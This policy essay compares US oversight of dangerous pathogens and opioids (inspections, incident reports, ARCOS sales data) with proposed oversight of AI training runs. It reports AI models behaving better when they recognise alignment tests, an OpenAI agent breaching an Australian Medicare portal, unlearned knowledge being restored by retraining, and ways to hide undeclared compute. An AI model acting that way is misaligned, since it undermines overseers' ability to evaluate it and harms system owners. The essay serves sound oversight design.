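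Models can regain removed knowledge, much as damaged spores may have recovered. In 2024, Jakub Łucki and colleagues found that further training on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous knowledge that a leading "unlearning" method was meant to erase. But Kyle O'Brien and colleagues reported in 2025 that it was much harder to give models dangerous knowledge if developers had filtered it out of the training data from the start.

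Testing a model is easier than testing anthrax in one way, because a test does not use up the model. Officials can run as many tests as they like on the exact file the developer plans to release. The hard part is thinking of the right tests, and a serious test would include trying to restore the missing abilities through further training.

The declaration should name the registered model that the new one came from, describe the method, give the results of those tests, and list every failed attempt. A developer that keeps adjusting a model until it passes a fixed test is doing what Dugway did with its irradiator, and may end up with a model that passes but still has the ability.

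The agency should keep the declaration and a list of everyone who receives the model, so that it can trace the copies without months of work if the declaration proves wrong. If the developer plans to publish the weights, officials would have to check the declaration first, because nobody could list every recipient or recall the copies.

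## Inspecting registered sites

The forms, inventories and certificates described above all come from the laboratory. FSAP sends inspectors to check them against the actual rooms and freezers. It carried out 196 inspections in 2024 for 230 registered entities, or about 85 for every 100. DEA investigators each have thousands of practitioners to cover, and until 2026 the agency left doctors and other prescribers out of its scheduled investigations.

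### What inspectors do

Inspectors come from the two agencies that run the programme, CDC and the agriculture department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). In 2024 CDC did 119 inspections alone, APHIS did 24, and the two did 53 together. The Federal Select Agent Program sorts them by main purpose:

| Type | What inspectors review | Number in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | The parts of a registration most likely to have problems, and whether the laboratory fixed earlier ones | 141 |
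| Renewal | Every registered room and document, normally every three years | 24 |
| Amendment | A proposed change, such as a new room | 15 |
| Maximum containment | Laboratories built for the most dangerous agents, such as Ebola virus | 9 |
| New entity | Everything in a first application | 5 |
| Compliance | A laboratory with known problems | 2 |

Nearly three-quarters of the 2024 visits were partial. That share varies from year to year because many registrations come up for renewal together. In 2022, inspectors did 120 renewal inspections and 51 verification visits, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Analysis of FSAP Inspection Report Departures*.

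A 2017 GAO review of the programme found that a simple laboratory may get one or two inspectors for a day, while a large one may get ten for a couple of weeks. The average visit in 2015 lasted three days, according to the Federal Select Agent Program (2016). Inspectors work through checklists based on the regulations and standard biosafety guidelines. They read the laboratory's plans, training records and inventory, walk through the rooms and interview staff. They do not test whether the laboratory's procedures work, because the programme considers such testing the laboratory's job. This helps explain how Dugway stayed registered for years while it shipped live anthrax.

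### What they find

Inspectors nearly always find possible breaches of the rules. CDC recorded 8,111 in 500 inspections from 2013 to 2015, according to *CDC Generally Met Its Inspection Goals for the Federal Select Agent Program* (2017), a study by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). Each of the 275 entities had at least two, the median was 22, and one had 161.

From 2019 to 2023, FSAP recorded 3,447 breaches, which it calls departures, in 940 inspections. That is fewer than four per inspection, compared with about 16 in the earlier period. Some of the drop may come from a change in counting, because FSAP now lists lesser problems separately as "general concerns". Adding those back brings the figure to about five. FSAP also says the average fell from 4.2 in 2019 to 3.1 in 2023, but its totals for 2023 (771 departures in 198 inspections) give an average of 3.9.

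Biosafety accounted for 44 per cent of the later departures, security and records for 13 per cent each, and training for 12 per cent. The Federal Select Agent Program grades each departure by severity, and its *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* gives examples. A copying error in an inventory is rated low. A false ceiling that an intruder could get past without special tools is moderate. An inventory so inaccurate that nobody could tell whether material was missing is serious. From 2019 to 2023, 75 per cent of departures were low, 20 per cent moderate and 5 per cent serious.

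Laboratories seldom repeated a departure. FSAP counted 119 repeats over the five years, or about one in 29 departures. The share was highest for training, at about a tenth.

### The ladder of responses

Most inspections end with a list of corrections, and the laboratory uploads evidence that it has made them. FSAP may also watch a struggling laboratory more closely and visit more often. Beyond that, it has five main options:

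| Response | What it means | 2015 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective action plan | The laboratory agrees a timetable for fixing serious or repeated faults | 6 | 1 |
| Suspension | Work stops, but the laboratory may keep its stock in secure storage | 3 | 0 |
| Revocation | The laboratory loses its registration | None reported | 0 |
| Referral for penalties | Investigators in the health or agriculture department consider a fine | 4 | 1 |
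| Notice to the FBI | FSAP passes on a security problem or possible crime | 16 | 14 |

The corrective plan is voluntary, but a laboratory that declines one must fix everything within 30 days or risk suspension or revocation of its registration. In 2017 the maximum fine was $500,000 per violation for a laboratory and $250,000 for an individual.

Nine of the 14 notices to the FBI in 2024 were reports of lost material, which FSAP always passes on, and others concerned a suspected phishing email and a trespasser who never reached a registered room. Most of the notices were therefore not sanctions. The table's zero for suspensions leaves out a milder order, the "immediate action" finding, which FSAP issues when inspectors find a danger that cannot wait. It can halt one activity or close one room. FSAP reports issuing ten of these to four laboratories in 2024.

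### How quickly laboratories hear

FSAP aims to send its final report within 30 business days, counted from the Monday after the inspection, and any immediate action finding within ten. GAO found that 27 per cent of CDC's reports in 2016 missed the 30-day target and that the slowest took 224 business days. FSAP issued 208 reports in 2023 (Federal Select Agent Program, 2024) and 197 in 2024, all on time. More inspectors and closer tracking probably both helped.

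In 2025 the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) issued 164 inspection reports, 88 per cent of them on time. The average wait was 19 business days, up from 16. Congress had let the two departments' funding lapse from 1 October to 12 November, and FSAP reports that 19 of the 20 late reports followed that lapse and took 38 to 57 business days. Allowing for inspections reported in a different year, FSAP did about 169 inspections in 2025, roughly 14 per cent fewer than in 2024. It sent only two immediate action findings.

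### Good compliance or lenient inspectors

In its 2024 annual report, FSAP cites the small number of compliance problems as evidence that most laboratories follow the rules. Lenient inspectors would also report few problems, so other evidence is needed to tell whether most laboratories comply.

*Characterization of Departures from Regulatory Requirements Identified During Inspections* (Bjork and Sosin, 2017) analysed 296 CDC-led inspections from 2014 and 2015. In unannounced inspections, 21 per cent of biosafety findings were in the upper risk levels, compared with 12 per cent in announced ones. For security findings, the figures were 18 and 7 per cent. Laboratories apparently tidy up when they know inspectors are coming, although CDC may also have chosen laboratories it already distrusted for unannounced inspections.

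The pandemic provides a second, rough test of whether surprise inspections find more, because FSAP announced almost all its inspections in 2021 and 2022. Inspectors found 11 serious departures per 100 inspections in those two years, compared with 22 per 100 in 2019 and 2023 combined, when 44 per cent of visits were unannounced. But the comparison is unconvincing because in 2020 inspectors announced nearly nine in ten visits, did many of them remotely, and still found 23 per 100. FSAP has still moved towards surprise visits, which made up 62 per cent of the total in the first seven months of 2024.

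Another test would be to send a second team to the same laboratory without showing it the first team's report. If the second team found eight faults and the first had already reported six of them, the first team's estimated detection rate would be about 75 per cent. The true rate would probably be lower, because both teams would tend to find the same obvious faults. In an older round of audits that came close to this test, HHS OIG auditors checked eight registered laboratories and found at each one a weakness that could have compromised its safeguards against loss.

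Laboratories must also inspect themselves every year, but these checks are a poor substitute for federal inspections. Eighteen CDC inspectors told HHS OIG that they doubted whether laboratories did these checks thoroughly or documented them well enough.

Officials may also have punished rarely because they lacked suitable penalties. In a 2015 internal review, CDC staff found that enforcement options were limited and hard to match to the range of faults that inspectors reported. FSAP finished its severity scale in September 2017 partly for this reason.

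The clearest sign of leniency is FSAP's treatment of the government's own laboratories. GAO found that FSAP had referred various laboratories to HHS OIG for failing to kill pathogens properly, but had not referred health department laboratories over two such incidents in 2014. No federal laboratory had ever paid a civil fine under the programme. HHS OIG argued that fining one would only move money within the government, and that corrective plans work better. Only one of the ten registrations that FSAP suspended or revoked from 2003 to 2016 belonged to a federal laboratory, but this proves little because only about 15 per cent of entities were federal.

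### CDC's own laboratory, and GAO's criticisms

CDC inspects other organizations' laboratories and also runs high-containment laboratories of its own. In June 2014, scientists at one of them in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria with acid so that colleagues could study the samples in less protected rooms. They had not shown that the treatment killed anthrax spores, and they waited only a day for signs of growth before sending the samples out. About a week later, staff noticed bacteria growing on a test plate that they had kept by chance. Dozens of employees had potentially been exposed, and many took antibiotics. Nobody fell ill, and CDC later judged it very unlikely that anyone had come into contact with live anthrax.

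To address this conflict of interest, the agencies agreed in 2012 that APHIS would lead inspections of CDC's laboratories, and in 2015 that CDC would lead inspections of the agriculture department's. GAO's 2017 review found that APHIS had still led at least three inspections of its own department's laboratories after the 2015 change, because officials had overlooked it. CDC inspectors also still joined inspections of CDC laboratories, because APHIS had too few people with the knowledge of human diseases that the swap required.

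GAO's other main criticism was that inspectors might not be looking at the riskiest work. Scientists and laboratory managers complained that inspectors spent hours counting vials, which is a weak defence against theft. Some described inspectors checking that a "Rob" in one record was the "Robert" in another. No laboratory had reported a theft since 2003, while the recent serious incidents had all involved safety. APHIS officials replied that Congress had set up the programme to prevent terrorism, but they also admitted that checking a lock is much easier than checking whether people work safely. AI inspectors would be similarly tempted to check passwords and door badges instead of the quality of safety tests.

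GAO made 11 recommendations and has since marked all of them as implemented. The two agencies now check before each inspection that the right one is leading it. They commissioned an outside review of the programme's independence, which reported in 2019. They also schedule inspections using two scores, one based on the laboratory's size and the agents it holds, and the other on its past breaches.

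The scores are an improvement, but they rank laboratories, whereas GAO had asked FSAP to work out which *activities* were riskiest. They help decide where inspectors go more than what they examine. The second score also depends on earlier inspections, so a laboratory that hides its problems well will look safe. Still, the findings have shifted in the direction the critics wanted. Security made up 29 per cent of CDC's findings from 2013 to 2015 and 13 per cent of FSAP's from 2019 to 2023, while biosafety rose from 31 to 44 per cent.

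### What a clean inspection is worth

Suppose 50 of a registry's 1,000 entries have a serious hidden fault, and inspectors find 80 per cent of such faults when they visit. These numbers are invented, because FSAP does not publish an estimate of what its inspectors miss.

Without visits, 5 per cent of the entries have an undetected fault. If inspectors visit 850 sites chosen at random, they reach about 42 of the 50 faulty ones and find the fault at 34. That leaves 16 faulty entries among the remaining 966, or about 1.7 per cent. If they visit every site, they find the fault at 40, which leaves 10 among the remaining 960, or 1.0 per cent.

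The 1.7 per cent is an average. An entry has about a 1 per cent chance of containing an undetected fault if inspectors have visited the site and found it clean, and a 5 per cent chance if they haven't visited. A registry should therefore record the date of the last visit next to each entry. FSAP's rate of 85 inspections per 100 entities overstates the share of sites visited in a year, because some were inspected more than once.

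The calculation assumes that bad sites are as likely as good ones to get a visit, that inspectors never report a fault that isn't there, and that every fault is equally easy to find. The last assumption is the weakest. Suppose 40 of the 50 bad sites are careless and inspectors catch 80 per cent of them, while the other ten hide their faults and inspectors catch only 10 per cent. Visiting every site once then leaves eight careless sites and nine deceptive ones undetected. A second round of visits leaves about two careless sites and eight deceptive ones.

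Repeated inspections steadily remove careless violators and leave a small group made up mostly of people who cheat deliberately. More visits of the same kind barely reduce that group. Surprise visits, tips from staff and records held by outsiders are much better ways to find them.

Choosing sites by risk could improve the figures if the risk scores are accurate. If all 50 bad sites were among the 850 visited, the result would be about as good as visiting every site. But registrants who worked out how the scores were calculated could make their sites appear low-risk.

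### Inspecting a training run

FSAP's inspection schedule would suit AI badly. At 0.85 randomly timed visits a year, inspectors would have only about a one-in-four chance of visiting during the example developer's 108-day run. Their reports would also be too slow. If they visited on day 72, when pretraining ends, a report due in 30 business days would arrive around day 114, after the run had finished. An AI agency would need to tie its visits to the run, perhaps with one before day 0, one at the switch to reinforcement learning and a surprise visit at some other point. It would also need to report serious findings within days.

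The hardware would be the easiest thing to check. Inspectors could count the chips, or those in a random sample of racks, and compare the total with the number that the supplier confirmed before the run. They could then read the job records that the cluster's scheduling software keeps automatically, which list who started each job, on how many chips and for how long. The chip-hours in those records should add up to the compute in the developer's log.

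A developer could still run an undeclared job under a false name. Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights in their memory, so that inspectors could later check that the weights came from a declared run. Inspectors would then need to examine only a small sample of chips. To hide a second run of 10^25 FLOP inside the example cluster, the developer would have to divert about one chip in 12 for the whole 108 days. If inspectors picked 50 chips at random, they would have a (11/12)^50, or about 1.3 per cent, chance of missing every diverted one. The diversion would also delay the registered run by about ten days.

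This only works for the chips inspectors know about. The sample would not include a second cluster in another country, just as a laboratory's inventory would not include an unregistered freezer.

Inspectors should be more suspicious of evaluation results than of hardware, because the developer chooses which tests to run and which scores to show. They should ask for the results of every test, including the failed ones, and rerun a few on a saved copy of the model. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could identify many of its alignment tests as tests, and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. The effect is similar to a laboratory tidying up before an announced inspection, though the developer may not intend it.

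Staff interviews would probably reveal things that aren't in any log, such as a safety test that the team dropped to save a week. Engineers are more likely to mention this if they are interviewed without their managers and are legally protected from dismissal.

Some proposals would place evaluators inside companies permanently, much as the NRC keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors who can only send questions to a model will miss too much, and that auditors should have access to the weights, training methods and internal documents. Companies would find it harder to stage a good impression for resident evaluators, because there would be no visit to prepare for. But the evaluators might come to see things the company's way, which is one reason the NRC reassigns its resident inspectors after a few years. A government department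 that buys models from a developer would also be a poor choice to inspect it, for the reasons GAO gave about CDC and APHIS.

An AI agency would find it hard to hire inspectors. In August 2017 FSAP had 62 inspector posts, at least seven of them vacant, for about 276 laboratories. Inspectors often spent a third to a half of their time travelling, and APHIS had asked a security specialist to inspect ventilation systems. An AI agency would have far fewer sites to inspect, but it would compete with developers for the same small pool of people. Borrowing staff from one developer to inspect another would ease the shortage but increase the risk of exposing trade secrets.

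Developers have good reason to worry about trade secrets, because an inspector who reads the training logs learns what data and methods the company uses and could later take a job with a rival. The agency could have inspectors work on the company's premises, forbid them to copy logs, and bar them from joining a competitor for a year or two. Publishing findings would be harder than it is for FSAP, which can list common faults across more than 200 laboratories without identifying any of them. With a dozen developers, competitors could often guess which one a finding described.

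The rule also has to specify what happens when the agency misses a deadline. When FSAP sends a report late, the laboratory can usually keep working while it waits, but a developer may need the agency's permission to start or continue a run. If the developer couldn't proceed without an answer, a 43-day government shutdown like the one in 2025 would leave the example cluster idle at a cost of about $66 million. If applications were instead approved automatically after 30 days, as under the fast route for Schedule I research, a developer could file at the start of the shutdown and begin the run before any official had read the application.

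A better rule would let ordinary training go ahead once the deadline passed, but would require a decision before the steps that are hardest to undo, such as publishing the weights or sending them to another company. The agency should have to publish each deadline it misses. It should also be funded by fees, as DEA's drug diversion programme is, so that it could usually keep working when Congress fails to pass a budget.

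## Collecting incident and sales reports, and using them

Inspectors reach most laboratories about once a year. Between visits, officials depend on what registrants and their trading partners report. Laboratories report thefts, losses and releases to FSAP, and drug companies report their sales of the more dangerous drugs to DEA. Both systems have had serious failures. In 2006 a Texas university did not report an infection, and FSAP learned of it only after an outside group found the records. DEA received detailed records of billions of opioid pills and made little use of them.

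### What a count of incidents measures

FSAP's definition of a release covers the escape of a germ into the community and any event that exposes a worker, such as a needle prick, a torn glove or a bite from an infected mouse. A laboratory must tell FSAP within 24 hours of discovering a release and file a form within seven days, according to HHS OIG's *Entities’ Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (2018).

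The table draws on the government's reports to Congress and FSAP's annual reports. Laboratories reported no thefts in any of these years.

| Year | Losses | Releases, registered laboratories | Releases, unregistered laboratories | All releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 12 | 90 | 111 | 201 |
| 2018 | 8 | 66 | 127 | 193 |
| 2020 | 13 | 69 | 89 | 158 |
| 2023 | 8 | 87 | 128 | 215 |
| 2024 | 9 | 83 | 190 | 273 |

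The 273 releases in 2024 were 27 per cent more than in 2023. Registered laboratories reported four fewer, so the whole increase came from unregistered ones, mostly hospital and diagnostic laboratories that found a select agent in a patient's sample. CDC's *Report to Congress on the Notifications of Thefts, Losses, or Releases* (2019) attributes all 127 of the unregistered laboratories' reports in 2018 to someone handling the agent outside a safety cabinet, usually before knowing what it was. Laboratories also identified about 30 per cent more select agents in 2024 than in 2023, which probably explains part of the rise.

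The Federal Select Agent Program reports that laboratories gave 945 people medical checks or treatment after releases in 2024, and that nobody fell ill. Only 69 of them worked at registered laboratories, so the total is a poor guide to how safely registrants work.

Officials have also changed what they count. In 2008 they received 154 forms and decided that 38 did not describe a reportable event. In 2015 they left out 32 spills that had stayed inside containment, according to the reports to Congress that CDC (2017) released under the Freedom of Information Act. For 2019, the report to Congress gives 219 releases, according to Judicial Watch's *Records Reveal Safety Lapses Violations at US Labs*, while FSAP's annual summary gives 195 because it counts only incidents that exposed a worker.

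A reporting rule can greatly change a laboratory's incident rate. In 2010, staff at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick entered the maximum-containment rooms 11,011 times and recorded six incidents, or 0.054 per cent. The next year the rate was 0.261 per cent, nearly five times as high. The laboratory had started recording pinholes in outer gloves, partly to find out which brands were poor, according to CIDRAP News' *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk* (2013). The Army published the number of entries, so readers could calculate a rate, but FSAP publishes no comparable figure for hours worked or experiments done.

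### The infection at Texas A&M

On 9 February 2006 a microbiologist at Texas A&M University helped colleagues with an experiment that sprayed *Brucella* bacteria into the air of a sealed chamber. The team wanted her because she knew how to run the chamber, but she was not authorised to work with *Brucella* and had no training in it. She became infected while cleaning the chamber afterwards, and nobody noticed.

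CDC inspectors arrived for a routine visit 13 days later and found nothing to alert them. The microbiologist fell ill more than six weeks after the experiment, and her doctor took it for flu. When she got worse, a specialist found an unidentified microbe in her blood, and she remembered the *Brucella* work. A state laboratory confirmed the infection in April 2006. She told the university, which did not tell CDC, according to a 2009 GAO review.

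The case came out because Texas A&M is a public university, so its documents could be requested under the state's public records law. The Sunshine Project, a small group in Austin that monitored biodefence research, made such a request. According to GAO, the group found the lapse by chance while reading documents about something else. *Student Gets Brucella During Bioweapons Experiment* (Ross, 2007) reports that the university told CDC about the infection on 10 April 2007, 14 months after it happened and after repeated prodding from the group.

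CDC inspectors then found that several other workers had raised antibody levels to *Coxiella burnetii*, which causes Q fever. The university had not reported those either. On 30 June 2007 CDC ordered the university to stop all select agent work, and in late July it sent 18 investigators. They found that the university had run experiments without approval, could not account for three vials, and had given unapproved people access to select agents at least seven times, according to CIDRAP News' *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007).

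University officials said they thought they had to report only confirmed illnesses, not every exposure. That doesn't excuse their failure to report the microbiologist's illness, which a state laboratory had confirmed. Their defence is stronger for the workers with raised antibody levels, because the rules did not say how large a rise counted as an exposure. One of these workers had previously worked in a laboratory in China where the microbe was present, and another said his levels had been high for years. CDC nevertheless attributed the raised levels to exposures at the university.

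In September 2007 Texas A&M offered to pay a fine of $10,000, but it eventually agreed to pay $1 million, the largest penalty so far for breaking the select agent rules. Most earlier fines had been between $12,000 and $50,000, according to The Scientist's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus*. The health department could have asked for much more, because its rules allowed $500,000 per violation and it counted over a dozen, according to CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses*. The university settled without admitting liability.

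### Why reports rose afterwards

In the four years to the end of 2006, FSAP received about 21 reports a year. By 2010 it was receiving 275.

| Period | Reports of theft, loss or release | Releases with a confirmed infection in a person or animal |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–06 | 83 | 5 |
| 2007 | 71 | 1 |
| 2008 | 116 | 2 |
| 2009 | 243 | 1 |
| 2010 | 275 | 3 |
| 2011 | 247 | 1 |
| 2012 | 247 | 0 |
| 2013 | 219 | 2 |
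| 2014 | 195 | 3 |

One explanation for the rise in reports is that more laboratories were having more accidents. The Associated Press took this view in October 2007, according to Claims Journal's *Congressional Report Questions Germ Labs’ Security* (2007). GAO found that the number of high-containment laboratories under CDC's oversight rose from 415 to 1,362 between 2004 and 2008, though the number of people with access rose by only about a quarter. Reports to CDC rose about seventeenfold from 2004 to 2010, so this growth can explain only part of the increase.

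The infection counts in the third column are better evidence. Infections are hard to hide for long, because people fall ill and see doctors. If accidents had become ten times more common, infections should have risen sharply too, but they stayed between zero and three a year. More likely, laboratories had started reporting minor incidents that they used to keep to themselves.

CDC officials who studied the reports credited outreach and the guidance they issued in early 2008. The National Select Agent Registry's bulletin, *SA Gram*, dates the guidance to 27 February 2008, days after the announcement of the Texas fine, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The fine probably got the attention of registered laboratories. But guidance better explains the 153 reports of handling an agent outside a safety cabinet that unregistered laboratories sent in 2010, because CDC was unlikely to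 inspect or fine those laboratories.

Officials also settled the argument about antibodies. By 2015 they treated a clear rise in a worker's antibodies as a reportable release unless someone could show another cause, so a laboratory no longer has to decide whether an exposure happened before reporting it.

### Laboratories that report nothing

From 2013 to 2015, 201 of CDC's 275 registered entities reported no incidents. CDC worried that these entities might be riskier than those that reported often, and asked HHS OIG to look into it.

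Registered laboratories filed about 330 reports in those years, and 73 per cent of the 275 laboratories filed none. If chance alone had spread the reports, about 30 per cent would have filed none. The difference looks suspicious, but laboratories vary enormously. One that keeps a few frozen vials should have far fewer accidents than one where dozens of people work with infected animals every day.

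HHS OIG surveyed 21 laboratories, seven of which had never reported an incident. Those seven averaged three laboratory rooms each, compared with nine at the others, which supports the explanation that they had no incidents to report. HHS OIG found no evidence that any of the 21 were hiding incidents, but its check was weak because the auditors relied on the laboratories' own answers and on whether inspectors had ever cited them for failing to report. Inspectors can miss unreported incidents, as they did at Texas A&M, where they visited 13 days after the infection and cited nothing.

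Ten of the 21 named something that could discourage reporting, and eight of those mentioned fear of the consequences. One made the sensible and inexpensive suggestion of a separate form for releases, because the existing form groups them with thefts and makes a needle prick look like a crime. Staff who don't trust their employer can use the confidential hotlines that the health and agriculture departments run, but these have received at most five reports a year since 2015.

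### ARCOS and the opioid epidemic

DEA had the opposite problem, because drug companies sent it a great deal of data. Since the 1970s, manufacturers and distributors have reported their sales of the most tightly controlled drugs to a database, the Automation of Reports and Consolidated Orders System (ARCOS). Each record gives the drug, the quantity, the date and the buyer's DEA registration number. ARCOS tracks drugs only as far as the pharmacy, so it does not show which patients got the pills.

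A pharmacy that wants too many pills can split its orders among three distributors, and each of them will see an ordinary customer. Because ARCOS records the buyer's number with each sale, DEA can add the orders together. But companies normally report quarterly, so officials might not see a sale made in early January until mid-April.

A separate rule covers suspicious orders, which DEA defines as orders of unusual size, frequency or pattern. A distributor must have a system to spot them and must report any it finds to DEA. For decades these reports went to DEA's local offices.

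In October 2019 a review by the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that DEA had been slow to respond to the opioid epidemic and had not used its data well. DEA had set up a central database for suspicious orders in 2008, but it contained reports from only eight of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors. DEA also sets a yearly limit on how much of each drug companies may make, and it raised the limit for oxycodone by about 400 per cent between 2002 and 2013.

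GAO reported in January 2020 that DEA mostly analysed ARCOS data when a field office asked about a particular pharmacy or doctor, and did little automated searching for unusual buyers. GAO recommended that DEA use algorithms more and set clear targets so that it could tell whether its data work was reducing diversion.

By then the public could see some of the records. Counties and cities had obtained ARCOS data for a lawsuit against the drug companies, and the Washington Post and the owner of a West Virginia newspaper went to court to get it. In July 2019 a judge released the records for 2006 to 2012. They showed that companies had shipped about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills in those seven years. Norton, a small city in Virginia, received about 306 pills a year for each resident. Reporters had already found that distributors sent nearly nine million hydrocodone pills in two years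 to one pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, which had 392 residents.

The numbers still needed careful interpretation. Charleston County, South Carolina, looked like one of the worst places in the country, largely because a veterans' mail-order pharmacy there mailed pills to other states. A DEA analyst could have found this out with a phone call.

The data could also help officials act, when they used them. In 2010, 98 of the 100 doctors who dispensed the most oxycodone from their own offices were in Florida. State and federal officials closed many of these clinics, and the state tightened its laws. Florida's death rate from oxycodone overdoses fell by about half in two years.

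### Who was to blame

DEA's defenders point out that the law makes companies responsible for knowing their customers. DEA wrote to distributors in 2006 and 2007 to remind them, and later fined several, including McKesson, which paid $13 million in 2008 and $150 million in 2017. DEA also said only a tiny fraction of its registrants break the law. A 2016 law made it harder for DEA to immediately suspend a company's registration.

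The distributors replied that only DEA could see everyone's sales, and that it would not share them. They also argued that DEA had licensed the pharmacies and doctors and approved the quantities that manufacturers made, and that the rule on suspicious orders did not say how large an order was too large. Doctors had written most of the prescriptions in good faith, they said, and a wholesaler is badly placed to overrule a doctor. In July 2022 a federal judge in West Virginia accepted much of this and ruled for the three largest distributors, though an appeals court revived the case in 2025.

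I think the distributors are right about split orders but wrong about places like Kermit, because nobody needs national data to see that one pharmacy in a village of 392 people should not be selling millions of pills.

In 2018 Congress dealt with part of the distributors' complaint by requiring DEA to show a distributor how many other companies supply a customer and how much they sell to it in total, without naming those companies. Congress also required a central database for suspicious orders, which DEA opened in October 2019. In 2020 DEA proposed a rule giving distributors seven days to resolve a suspicious order or report it, but had not finalised it four years later. The three largest distributors agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years to settle most of the lawsuits, and to fund an independent clearinghouse that combines their sales data.

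The new incentives may instead lead companies to report too much. A company that risks a large fine for missing a suspicious order, and nothing for reporting a harmless one, will report nearly everything. Banks face a similar choice with suspicious transactions and filed about 4.6 million reports in 2023.

### Late reports about AI

From January 2027, American developers will face incident-reporting deadlines of 72 hours under New York law and 15 days under California law. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Each period starts when the company learns of the incident or has good reason to believe it happened, so a company that rarely looks for incidents will have few to report.

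California has not published any figures. The law requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish an anonymized summary every year, starting in January 2027. If the first summary lists no incidents, that would not mean that none occurred. FSAP received only 83 reports in its first four years, when thousands of people were already working with select agents.

An incident in Australia shows how slow reporting can be without a clear duty. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government was told only in September, according to the technology publication Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay was at least 63 days, counting from June 30 to September 1, which is more than four times California's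 limit.

California's limit probably would not have applied anyway. Most of its categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk, so a breach with minor effects is unlikely to qualify. A qualifying report would still have gone to an office in California, not to the people who ran the portal. The select agent rule handles this better because a laboratory that loses a vial must also contact the police. An AI rule should require a developer whose model enters a system without permission to tell the system's owner within a day or two.

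Outsiders are also less likely to catch a late report from an AI developer. The Sunshine Project could request Texas A&M's records because the university was a public body. AI developers are private companies, and New York exempts their incident reports from its public records law. Employees and the owners of affected systems are the most likely to reveal a late report, so whistleblower protection matters more at AI companies than at a state university.

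### Reporting points for the example run

For the example run on 32,000 rented chips, a registry could copy ARCOS and have the cloud company report separately from the developer:

| When | Developer reports | Cloud company reports |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The run has started | Number of chips it has handed over |
| Days 30, 60 and 90 | Compute so far (about 3.3, 6.6 and 10 × 10^25 FLOP), and all incidents or a signed statement that there were none | Chip-hours used, about 23 million in each 30 days |
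| Day 72 | End of pretraining, with the results of every safety test so far | Nothing |
| Day 108 | Final compute and every place that holds the weights | Final chip-hours |
| Within 24 hours of discovery | Theft or unexplained copying of the weights, a model entering a system without permission, or a person or model switching off safety monitoring | Signs that an outsider has got into the cluster |

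Suppose the cloud company reports 30 million chip-hours for the first 30 days. The 32,000 chips the developer declared could have supplied only 23 million, so it must be using about 9,700 more. An official could notice this on day 31 without visiting anyone.

The central registry would also reveal split orders. If the developer rented from three cloud companies and did 4 × 10^25 FLOP with each, none would see a run above 10^26 FLOP. The registry could tell each company the customer's total without naming its rivals, as DEA now does for distributors.

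The signed statement of no incidents is useful because a false one would be a crime in itself. But it would be a formality if nobody checked it, so inspectors should compare it with the developer's internal incident log when they visit. The penalty for hiding an incident should also be much more severe than the penalty for having one. Similarly, in American aviation, pilots who report an accidental violation to a NASA-run system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

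The office that inspects developers should read these reports, because it can compare them with the approved plan and send an inspector. California's Office of Emergency Services mainly coordinates the response to fires and earthquakes. It is well suited to taking a call at night about a model attacking a hospital, but poorly suited to judging whether a compute figure is plausible. Under the FRONTIER Act the Commerce Department would receive the reports, and it would have to give them to staff with the power to ask questions.

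FSAP's procedure is worth copying. CDC staff decide whether an event happened and write to the laboratory with the causes they found. The laboratory must reply, and the file stays open until the laboratory has fixed the problem.

At 90 runs a year and six routine reports per run, the office would receive 540 reports, or about ten a week, plus the cloud companies' figures. Two analysts could read them all. The office should publish how many reports it receives, how many it follows up and how many lead to a visit. If DEA had published those numbers for suspicious orders, Congress might have noticed much earlier that the reports were sitting in local offices.

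## Finding people who never registered

Vetting, inspections and incident reports all start from the list of registrants, so they do little to find a laboratory that never applied. Some unregistered holders have forgotten what is in their freezers, others do not know that the rule covers them, and a few are hiding. Officials can reach the first two groups with a form and a reminder, but they usually need help from a supplier, a neighbour or an employee to find someone who is hiding.

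### Forgotten vials

Since the possession rules took effect in 2003, organisations have reported at least 100 discoveries of select agents they were not registered to hold, according to CDC's January 2024 proposal. That is about five a year. Many of the samples came from studies whose staff had left without handing them on. Some vials were labelled with outdated names for the microbe, so a search for the current name would have missed them. Others were in laboratories that had stopped working with the agent, in some cases decades before the rules existed.

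The best-documented find was on 1 July 2014 on the Maryland campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had laboratories. An FDA scientist clearing a shared cold room before a move found 12 cardboard boxes with no clear owner. They held 327 sealed glass vials, six of them labelled as smallpox virus. After smallpox was eradicated, governments had agreed to keep the virus in only two places, CDC and a Russian laboratory.

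FDA (2016) used the labels to date the vials to between 1946 and 1964. The building was built in 1968, so someone must have moved them there, but no investigator has identified who. The FDA had not made a complete inventory of its laboratories in 1980, when eradication became official, or in 2003, when select agent registration began. Several groups shared the cold room, and no one person was responsible for it. Kenneth Bernard's *Report of the Blue Ribbon Panel*, a review commissioned by NIH, adds that NIH failed to account for all its select agents when it first registered. The panel found no sign of malicious intent.

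NIH was a registered entity at the time, with approved high-containment laboratories on the same campus. Its entry may have been accurate about those laboratories, but it left out the cold room because NIH did not know what was stored there.

The response was slow and a little clumsy. The scientist found the vials at about 12:30, and the NIH official responsible for select agents did not hear until about 5:30. A manager then carried the boxes to a secure laboratory by hand. Nobody fell ill, but the panel thought the packaging and transport created safety and security risks, according to CIDRAP's *Panel's smallpox sample probe yields policy recommendations, lingering questions*. The panel also criticised officials for dealing with earlier lapses one at a time without looking for a common cause.

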